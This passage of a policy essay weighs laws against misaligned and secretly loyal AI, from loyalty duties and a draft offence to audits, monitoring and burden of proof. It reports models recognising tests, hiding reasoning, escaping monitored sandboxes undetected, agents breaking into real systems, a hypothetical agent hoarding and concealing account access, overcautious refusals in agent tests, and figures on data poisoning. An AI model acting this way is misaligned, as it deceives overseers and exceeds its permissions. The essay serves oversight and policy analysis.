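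In Congress, Senator Mark Warner has proposed the AI AGENT Act. According to his office (2026), AI agents would "act with a duty of loyalty to their user" under the Act. Users could authorise an agent to deal with large online platforms on their behalf and "in their best interests", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Companies offering these agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that users could not waive the agents' duties, so a company could not escape them through its terms of service.

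This would give the washing-machine customer an agent that works for her. It could compare the two machines on the retailer's site, while the retailer's assistant kept working for the retailer. That seems better for shopping than asking one assistant to serve both sides. But PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports that only platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to admit outside agents. The company behind the customer's agent might also have conflicts of interest, so the duty of loyalty would still be necessary.

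It is less clear what the proposal would require of a platform's own assistant. Tech Policy Press describes a ban on "double agents", assistants that appear to work for the user but benefit the platform at the user's expense. PYMNTS, citing an analysis of the bill, mentions a duty of care, which in fiduciary law would not usually stop a competent assistant from favouring the platform that owns it. Warner released the text in June 2026 as a discussion draft, to collect comments before introducing it, and by July Davis Wright Tremaine was calling it S. 5051.

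*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law backed by consumer groups, takes a more specific approach and forbids companies to use people's chats to choose or tailor advertisements. Fairplay, one of the groups behind it, says that legislators have introduced it in seven states and, as H.R. 9619, in Congress. The ban is much easier to apply than a general duty of loyalty, but also easier to avoid. The bill defines an advertisement as something the chatbot provider displays in exchange for payment or another benefit from the brand. The ban could therefore apply if a manufacturer paid for its washing machine to appear first, but probably not if the retailer promoted its own brand, because nobody would have paid for the promotion.

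### A ban on concealed principals

Neither disclosure nor a duty to users is designed for a hostile state or a rogue employee who plants a secret loyalty in a model. Existing criminal law covers some of these people. Banerjee and Aarne think the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against others, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, nobody has tested that law against an employee who corrupts a model using access the company gave them.

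A new offence would need at least a principal, concealment and a disposition to act for the principal. A first draft might read:

> A person commits an offence if they intentionally give an AI system a disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, and conceal from its users whose interests those are.

Businesses routinely give AI systems lawful confidential instructions, and the draft should not punish them for it. The retailer might tell its shopping assistant to suggest own-brand products first, keep wholesale prices secret and refuse to repeat its instructions. The assistant has a principal and a disposition to act, but the retailer's name is at the top of the page. The retailer commits no offence because customers know whom the assistant works for, even though they do not know its instructions. The draft seems right to make it an offence to run the same assistant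 on a site that claims to be an independent comparison service.

A more serious problem is that the draft could make it a crime to obey the law. A bank might have its assistant look for signs of money laundering and report them to the authorities without telling the customer, because in many countries the law forbids banks to warn customers about such reports. The draft would also treat a manufacturer's secret payment to the retailer as the same offence as a foreign state corrupting a model, although a fine for undisclosed advertising would be enough for the payment.

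Both problems come from concentrating on what users know. A better draft would ask what the operator knows, meaning the business that runs the system:

> A person commits an offence if they intentionally give an AI system a disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group against those of its operator or users, and conceal that disposition from the operator or from an authority entitled to inspect the system.

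The bank no longer breaks the rule, because it knows its own instructions and has no reason to hide them from an inspector. The retailer that takes secret payments breaks the rule only if it also deceives an inspector. If it doesn't, a disclosure rule can deal with the payments. The foreign state and the rogue employee both break the rule, as do company executives who plant a loyalty in a model that other businesses use without knowing about the loyalty.

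The rule would be harder to apply to an executive who corrupts a model for use only inside their own company, because the company arguably knows whatever its executives know. The offence would then depend on whether an outside authority had a right to inspect the model. Researchers who plant loyalties in their own test models would not break the rule as long as they concealed nothing from inspectors.

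The offence does not require the system to have acted, so police would not have to wait for damage. Poisoned training data, or messages between the people who planned the attack, might prove the disposition even if tests of the model could not. But the offence requires intent, so it would not cover Grok 4 if xAI's account is accurate.

### Why Banerjee and Aarne prefer standards and testing

Banerjee and Aarne aim to prevent people from corrupting models rather than to create a new crime. They distinguish three grades of what they call model subversion. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent preference for the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Basic backdoors are more serious, and sophisticated secret loyalties, which need no trigger, are the most serious.

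Testers can find an ideological bias fairly easily by asking a model many political questions, though people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Banerjee and Aarne also note that news organisations and social media companies already enforce editorial policies, so "editorial standards" are hard to distinguish from "enforced loyalty". A criminal offence would suit this grade poorly. The government purchasing rules they suggest make more sense, because an agency can refuse to buy a biased model without proving that anyone meant to bias it.

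The other two grades may differ only in the model's ability. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might lead a more capable one to scheme. An offence that covered only sophisticated loyalties would therefore make a person's guilt depend on how capable the model turned out to be.

They consider foreign states the most likely attackers, and criminal penalties are unlikely to deter spies who stay in their own country. They also don't expect the market to solve the problem, because an AI company loses customers as soon as its service goes down, but a corrupted model may go unnoticed for months.

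A legal duty to filter poisoned text out of training data would not be enough. The 250 documents in Anthropic's poisoning experiment contained about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to plant a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens, to get the same amount through. A very large model might train on 100 trillion tokens, so the planted text would be only about 0.0003% of the total. This assumes that a model that large would be as easy to poison as the much smaller ones in the experiment.

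Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend combining several kinds of protection, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, would set out in voluntary standards. The first of three levels would protect against criminals and insiders with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million, and the third against states that could assign 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion to an attack. They prefer voluntary standards to compulsory audits because companies could choose protections to match their risks, and government buyers would have a benchmark.

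They also want government-led exercises in which friendly attackers try to corrupt AI systems. Their model is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked American military networks using only publicly available tools. The team's success exposed weak defences and eventually led to the creation of US Cyber Command. In the AI exercises, intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, while specialist firms would try to corrupt models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or critical-infrastructure status.

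These proposals are well suited to stopping foreign states and junior employees. They are weaker against senior executives, who Banerjee and Aarne say can often override security controls and may face unusual temptation as models become more powerful. An executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would be unlikely to volunteer the company for a strict standard. A criminal offence and a right of outside inspection would be more useful against executives.

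### Loyal systems and criminal users

A perfectly loyal system could still be dangerous. Suppose the washing machine arrives in good condition, and the customer asks her shopping agent to fake a photograph of a dent and claim a refund. An agent that served only her interests might do it. A more capable agent could help a company hide a fraud or a politician rig an election.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, want developers to design AI systems that follow the law. Under one version, a system would obey the rules that would apply to a human in its position, even if those rules don't legally bind an AI. California's SB 53 already makes a similar comparison when it refers to conduct by a model that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a human committed it. In 2025 work on law-following AI, Cullen O'Keefe, who contributed to the 2026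 paper, and other co-authors went further by proposing to change the law so that it places duties directly on AI systems. Kolt and colleagues note that this may require treating the systems as legal actors, somewhat like corporations.

Defenders of loyalty can reply that the law has never required unlimited loyalty. Lawyers must serve their clients but may not help them commit fraud. Kolt and colleagues similarly describe the fiduciary duty proposed for AI as acting in users' best interests "while avoiding wrongdoing". A statute could limit the duty to lawful help.

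A strict limit would occasionally give bad results. Aguirre and colleagues imagine a passenger on the way to hospital who asks a self-driving car to exceed the speed limit by five miles per hour. They suggest that the car could remind the passenger of the law and let them accept responsibility. This is sensible for a small infraction in an emergency, but it cannot be the general rule, because a fraudster would accept responsibility too.

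Obeying the law may also not be enough. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a man who accidentally schedules dinner with a visiting secretary-general for the same night as his twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife. His assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Russell's point was that an assistant could obey the law and still treat other people badly. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a loyal assistant should reflect its user's manners and values, and should always give other people's interests some minimum weight. They concede that this would not restrain users with bad intentions. Kolt and colleagues call law a "lower bound" for AI behaviour, which leaves room for further requirements.

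Developers would also have to decide which country's law an agent should follow, and how to apply criminal laws that depend on a person's intentions. They might make their agents too cautious. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a test of agents against fiduciary duties in 47 scenarios, found that a model sometimes refused requests it had authority to carry out, citing concerns that the scenario did not justify. A law that punished companies when their agents broke rules, but not when they wrongly refused to help, would probably encourage such refusals.

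A habit of obeying the law might also limit the damage from a secret loyalty, since the model would refuse to commit crimes for its hidden principal. But anyone able to plant the loyalty could probably weaken that habit too. Obeying the law also would not protect the washing-machine customer from the retailer's assistant unless legislators had made that kind of steering illegal.

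## How could a regulator tell whether a system is misaligned or disloyal?

Nobody can observe an AI system's goals directly, so a regulator would have to infer them. The regulator could test the system, read the reasoning it writes down, examine the model's internal workings, search its training data and inspect the developer's records. It would probably catch the retailer's shopping assistant that favours washing machines with higher profit margins this way. The office-scheduling agent, which collects access to accounts and has learned to hide the habit, would be much harder to catch.

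### Behaviour in tests

To check the shopping assistant for steering, an inspector could repeat the same request and change only the retailer's profit on each machine. The retailer could defeat this test only by making the assistant treat inspectors differently from customers, which would be evidence of intent.

A good test result would prove much less about the scheduling agent than a bad one. The agent might have no tendency to misbehave, but it might also have recognised the test, or the test might not have offered it an account worth taking.

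The most advanced models now often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI research. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Developers report similar findings in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to describe its abilities and tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported increased signs of evaluation awareness.

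The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of runs, since the model may have decided that the situation was real or behaved the same way regardless. But a regulator who saw good behaviour in such a test could not tell how much of it depended on the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

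Regulators could make their tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real office work. They could also compare an agent's behaviour in tests with its logs from ordinary use, much as researchers compared Volkswagen cars' emissions in the laboratory with their emissions on the road. Regulators would need someone to share the logs with them, and they would have to recognise bad behaviour in those logs.

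### Written reasoning

Advanced models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, while they work on a problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this text is useful evidence. Complicated plans need working memory, and in the design that nearly all leading models use, a long enough series of steps has to pass through the written text. An agent with an elaborate plan would therefore probably write some of it down, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

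This reasoning applies only to plans that are too hard for the model to make without writing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that this limit and several others that monitors depend on are weakening. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, and deciding to ask for one unnecessary password takes much less thought than a six-minute problem.

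AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to do this, the experiment does not show how often a model would leave something out unprompted.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was similar in that sandbox, about 16% of its runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the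 most complicated steps.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these experiments, says that some of the properties are weakening faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

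A system's written plan to deceive its developer is still strong evidence of misalignment or disloyalty, though someone would have to rule out role-play or a hypothetical discussion. Finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence against either than it used to be.

### The model's internals and its training data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could find a goal that researchers had planted in a model. The researchers trained the model to give whatever answers it predicted would score highly with reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned that these programs gave higher scores for odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained.

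Three of the teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not find it. Some of the successful investigators used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label. They also searched the training data for documents that might explain the model's odd behaviour. Asking the model about its objective did not work under realistic conditions.

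This result is encouraging for inspectors with full access, but the teams had an easier task than a regulator would. They knew it was an auditing exercise, so they had good reason to keep looking. The training data also contained documents describing the odd preferences. No document describes the scheduling agent's goal, so investigators would have to work it out from records of what the training rewarded. A planted loyalty is more likely to leave suspicious documents and a record of who added them.

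Lamerton and Roger (2026) later found, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, that audits from outside mostly missed the loyalties planted in their test models, which suggests that the fourth team's failure was not just bad luck.

Examining a model's internals is also difficult. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that simple probes, small programs trained to read a model's internal activity, could detect models that researchers had taught to misbehave on a cue. Nobody yet knows whether this would work on a model trained to deceive such tools. AISI also warns that future models' internal workings may be harder to interpret. Even a reliable probe produces only a score, so an expert would have to persuade a court that a high score meant the model had a hidden goal and wasn't just processing text about deception.

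### The developer's records

A developer's files may contain failed tests, staff concerns and logs of earlier misbehaviour that no outsider could reproduce. The most thorough public case a developer has made about its own models is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that their known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. It separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would presumably include a planted loyalty, is low.

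Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

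The assurance is therefore much weaker than the word "low" suggests. It depends on what the models covered by the report could do, so a more capable successor would need a new argument.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who read only the public version would have got too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

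Records can also mislead when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained another incident. Staff found them while assembling files that METR, an outside organization, had requested. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, but it relied on Claude, its own model, to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant.

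### What a test result is worth

Even a fairly accurate test can give a misleading answer when few models are misaligned. Imagine a regulator that tests 1,000 models, of which 20, or 2%, are misaligned. The test catches 80% of the misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 16 misaligned models and 49 harmless ones:

chance that a flagged model is misaligned = 16 ÷ (16 + 49) ≈ 25%

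About three out of four flagged models are harmless, because there were so many more harmless models to begin with.

Now imagine that most of the misaligned models recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them. Sixteen misaligned models pass, along with 931 harmless ones:

chance that a model that passes is misaligned = 16 ÷ (16 + 931) ≈ 1.7%

Before the test, the chance was 2%, so a pass has told the regulator almost nothing.

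| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned models flagged** | 16 | 4 |
| **Harmless models flagged** | 49 | 49 |
| **Chance that a flagged model is misaligned** | 25% | 8% |
| **Misaligned models that pass** | 4 | 16 |
| **Harmless models that pass** | 931 | 931 |
| **Chance that a model that passes is misaligned** | 0.4% | 1.7% |

A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. A model flagged by two independent tests of the better kind would have about an 84% chance of being misaligned. But a model that recognises one test may recognise the other for the same reason, and passing the second would then add very little evidence that the model is aligned.

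The regulator also has to guess how common misalignment is, because nobody knows whether 2% is the right figure. If 20% of models were misaligned, the better test would flag 160 misaligned models and 40 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have an 80% chance of being misaligned. Two experts could therefore agree about a test's accuracy and still disagree about whether a model that failed it was probably dangerous.

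### Who should have to prove it?

With evidence this poor, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose. If the law required a regulator to prove that a model was more likely than not misaligned before banning it, one failed test in the first example would not be enough. If the law instead required the developer to prove that its model was not misaligned, passing the weaker test would not be enough, even though the model was very probably harmless.

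In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill from Anthropic. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the bill seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the government. That bar would be especially hard to meet if a model had a hidden goal, because a regulator could rarely show that the danger was imminent before the model acted.

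The burden of proof could depend on what the regulator wants to do. One failed test could be enough to give inspectors access to the developer's files and require more tests, and it might also justify a short delay. If a delay would cost the developer €50 million and a misaligned model would cause €1 billion of damage on average, a 25% chance of misalignment makes the delay worthwhile, because the expected damage is €250 million. A fine or a permanent ban should require much stronger proof, such as logs that show the model repeatedly breaking into accounts.

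The developer also has most of the evidence, so the law could reasonably make it explain a suspicious result. Under EU discrimination law, once an employee establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Similarly, if a test showed that the shopping assistant's rankings followed the retailer's profits, the retailer could have to show an innocent reason. If the retailer had deleted the relevant records, a court could assume that they were unfavourable to it.

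Shifting the burden of proof would be harder to justify when someone faces prison for planting a secret loyalty. Prosecutors in such a case would need evidence about the person, and a suspicious test result would mainly help them decide where to look.

### What inspectors would need to see

An inspector investigating the shopping assistant would mostly need its instructions and the retailer's profit figures. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that an inspector investigating the scheduling agent would need access to the model's internals and training data. The inspector would also need records of what the training rewarded, logs from internal use, and private interviews with staff.

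Companies have begun to give outside evaluators some access voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from their internal agents, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team had six members and company hardware, and Anthropic could not veto its risk analysis.

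METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is an example of such access. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

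That concern is legitimate, but public and private versions can differ in important ways. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

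A law could give inspectors unredacted documents and punish them for leaks, but the public would then have to trust the inspectors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such trust is not enough while the science is so immature. She writes that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it and companies cannot get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

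These aims are compatible if the regulator decides what to withhold. It could keep details of training methods confidential and describe what it had left out, as METR did. Inspectors could also work on the developer's premises, which would avoid creating another copy of the model that could be stolen.

### Regulating the developer's process

Even with full access to a system, a regulator would have no reliable test for misalignment or disloyalty. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that a rule may require technology that does not exist, and that regulation may then become "window dressing". A rule requiring a certificate that a model is aligned would have this problem.

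Audits need criteria that different auditors can apply consistently, and auditors who are independent of the companies they examine. Good audits are also expensive. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and dealt mainly with one question. Licensing requires standards that apply whatever a model is used for, and an agency able to supervise the licence holders. It may also protect established companies, which can afford the process, from new competitors.

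A law could instead regulate how developers work, requiring them to keep logs, isolate dangerous tests from the internet, record who changes the training data and investigate signs of deception. An inspector can check whether they comply without determining what a model's goals are. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, discusses how policy could help keep models' written reasoning available to monitors.

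These duties would have to start before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI hopes to work out good practices with developers rather than impose requirements on them. These practices could later become formal standards.

A rule about process would have helped with the scheduling agent. It could have required the testers to record the agent's habit and check whether their corrections had removed it or only taught the agent to hide it. The testers might still have got the answer wrong. A developer can follow every required step and still release a misaligned system, so compliance should not exempt the developer from having to withdraw the system later.

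The required steps can also become outdated. A duty to read models' written reasoning is less useful once models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so developers should also have to measure how well their monitoring works. They could do this by staging misbehaviour and counting how much their monitors catch. If a monitor caught 90 of 100 staged break-ins with one model but only 60 with the next, the developer would have to restrict the new model's access until the monitoring improved.

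## Should the law wait for documented harm?

A regulator that cannot reliably test for hidden goals will also have trouble documenting the harm those goals cause. Waiting for documented harm is therefore riskier with misaligned and disloyal AI than with a product such as faulty hiring software, where rejected applicants can complain. Acting early is also risky, because legislators may burden useful products to prevent harm that would never have happened.

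### Rare disasters

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues for early action in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). A "black swan" is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt thinks that AI could cause such events and that nobody has enough reason to prevent them. People, including lawmakers, tend to overlook rare events with very large consequences, and conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. AI companies are under pressure to outpace competitors and would not bear most of the cost of harm to society. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, even if its model does $200 billion of damage.

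Kolt criticises the form of the precautionary principle that puts safety above everything else, because it ignores what people lose by not using a technology. He prefers to give extra weight to the worst cases, and draws on Cass Sunstein's work on the maximin rule, under which a regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein considers maximin a poor guide to most public policy but useful when nobody can assign probabilities to the dangers.

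Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is hard to apply here because strict regulation has worst cases too. It might delay a drug that would have stopped a pandemic, or leave the most capable models to a less careful country. Someone has to decide which of these disasters are plausible enough to count, and that requires the kind of rough probability judgment that maximin was supposed to avoid.

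### Regulating AI as a technology

Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that regulators should oversee how developers design, train and test AI systems, as well as how people use them. They think many risks are inherent in the technology and exist wherever it operates. They also expect one approval process to be more efficient than a separate law for each danger, and to catch some harms that nobody has foreseen. Regulators would ask whether a system can operate safely, "not simply whether a system has caused some particular harm".

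Arbel and colleagues argue that uncertainty about AI's risks, which sceptics often point to, is not by itself a reason to leave the technology unregulated, because its benefits are just as uncertain. They compare AI to nuclear power and research on deadly viruses, valuable activities that governments do not let just anyone carry out.

The comparison with nuclear regulation supports having a regulator, but it makes the job look easier than it would be, because nobody can measure an AI system's hidden goals the way a nuclear inspector can measure radiation.

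### Harms that nobody can undo

A court can stop a shopping assistant that steers its customers and order refunds, but it cannot retrieve every copy of a secretly loyal model once someone has published the weights. A model that had copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control would be at least as hard to recall.

Economists have a general argument for caution in such cases. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. People who preserve the land can still develop it later, but development is hard to undo. So if people expect to learn more about the land's value, keeping the choice open has value in itself.

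Regulation can also be hard to reverse. The agencies and compliance firms that depend on a law rarely support its repeal, and repeal does not undo all of the law's effects, such as deterring people from founding companies. But legislators can at least repeal a bad statute, as Nevada's did with its definition of artificial intelligence. The argument from irreversibility is convincing for loss of control and published model weights, but it is a much weaker justification for an early law on flattering chatbots.

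Supporters of waiting can point to the agent attacks of 2026, which gave legislators a good deal of evidence while doing limited damage: some servers had to be rebuilt and some records were lost. Waiting would do fairly little harm if small AI failures always came before large ones. But they may not, and the most worrying kind of misaligned model would be one that avoided small, visible failures.

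### Estimates that nobody can check

The best case for waiting is that estimates of the risk are unreliable. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways to estimate a risk. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. When there is neither a record nor a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are personal judgments. Nobody can check these estimates either, because a forecaster's skill can only be tested on events that happen fairly often.

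A survey gives some support to these doubts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. They asked other researchers how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so at least some of these answers are unreliable.

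Narayanan and Kapoor recommend government policies that would help even if the danger were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development that make sense only if the danger is great.

Their criticism applies less to milder forms of misalignment, which have now been documented. In AISI's hacking exercise, for example, agents went beyond the simulation in about 8% of runs. That rate was measured, but it does not establish how often an office assistant with its safeguards on would do the same. The criticism still holds for loss of control, but a legislator who rejects a 5% estimate as guesswork would also be guessing if they assumed the risk was zero.

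### The veto of SB 1047

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill from state senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated large AI models before any of them had caused a disaster. It covered models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage.

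The dispute over documented harm had already weakened the bill. An earlier version let the state's attorney general sue a developer for poor safety practices before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic objected, and legislators then restricted most penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

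Newsom's point about small models is correct, and it applies particularly to secret loyalties, which do not need a large model, but it is a reason to widen a bill rather than veto it. His complaint about high-risk settings rests on the assumption that danger comes from use, which the RubyGems attack has since weakened. He also seems to have minded size thresholds less when the duties were lighter, since SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same figure of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill.

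### Do future systems distract from present ones?

Some critics think legislators should not spend time on future systems. In June 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics argue that AI already discriminates against people and invades their privacy, and that the companies responsible would much rather discuss machines that do not exist yet. Arbel and colleagues disagree with the critics, but they describe Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as acknowledging catastrophic risks while lobbying against many forms of meaningful regulation in the short term, which supports the critics' case.

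Arbel and colleagues reply that concern about one kind of harm tends to help with the other. A law that requires developers to submit systems for discrimination screening also gives regulators a chance to notice more dangerous behaviour, and legislators can amend the law later. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026), adds that scholars sometimes cause confusion by not making clear whether they are discussing present or future systems.

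In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. They showed different news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This does not settle whether such warnings would distract legislators, who have limited days in session and can pass only so many bills.

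For disloyal systems, the objection has little force, because a rule on commercial steering would protect people who are using shopping assistants now.

### What counts as evidence

Most people in this debate want policy to follow evidence, but they disagree about what to do while it is missing. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025), by 20 researchers including Narayanan, calls for policy built on credible evidence. It also calls for governments to help produce that evidence faster by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about safety, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers.

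Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose which findings to disclose. Researchers find it easier to study measurable harms that have happened before, so a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has looked. Secret loyalties are a clear example of a risk that could be neglected this way, because the people who know about one have strong reasons to hide it.

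Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for better evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect, because the evidence that smoking caused cancer was strong by 1969 and the industry was disputing it in bad faith, whereas experts with no financial interest in AI still disagree about loss of control.

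Both papers recommend laws that produce evidence, but they differ over the burden of proof. Bommasani and colleagues put more emphasis on how evidence should justify a rule, while Casper and colleagues think the first rules should make companies reveal the evidence.

Evidence can also include predictions of harm that has not yet been documented. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto and Bommasani helped to write, counts predictions as evidence when they are based on technical methods and historical experience. The report gives the example of a nuclear weapon, whose destructive power people could predict without seeing one explode.

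### A rule that costs $1 billion

Suppose a law makes 50 developers spend $20 million each on testing and monitoring, for a total of $1 billion. If it works, it will prevent an AI disaster that would otherwise do $200 billion of damage. The law is worth its cost if the expected damage it prevents is greater than $1 billion:

chance of the disaster × $200 billion > $1 billion

chance of the disaster > 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5%

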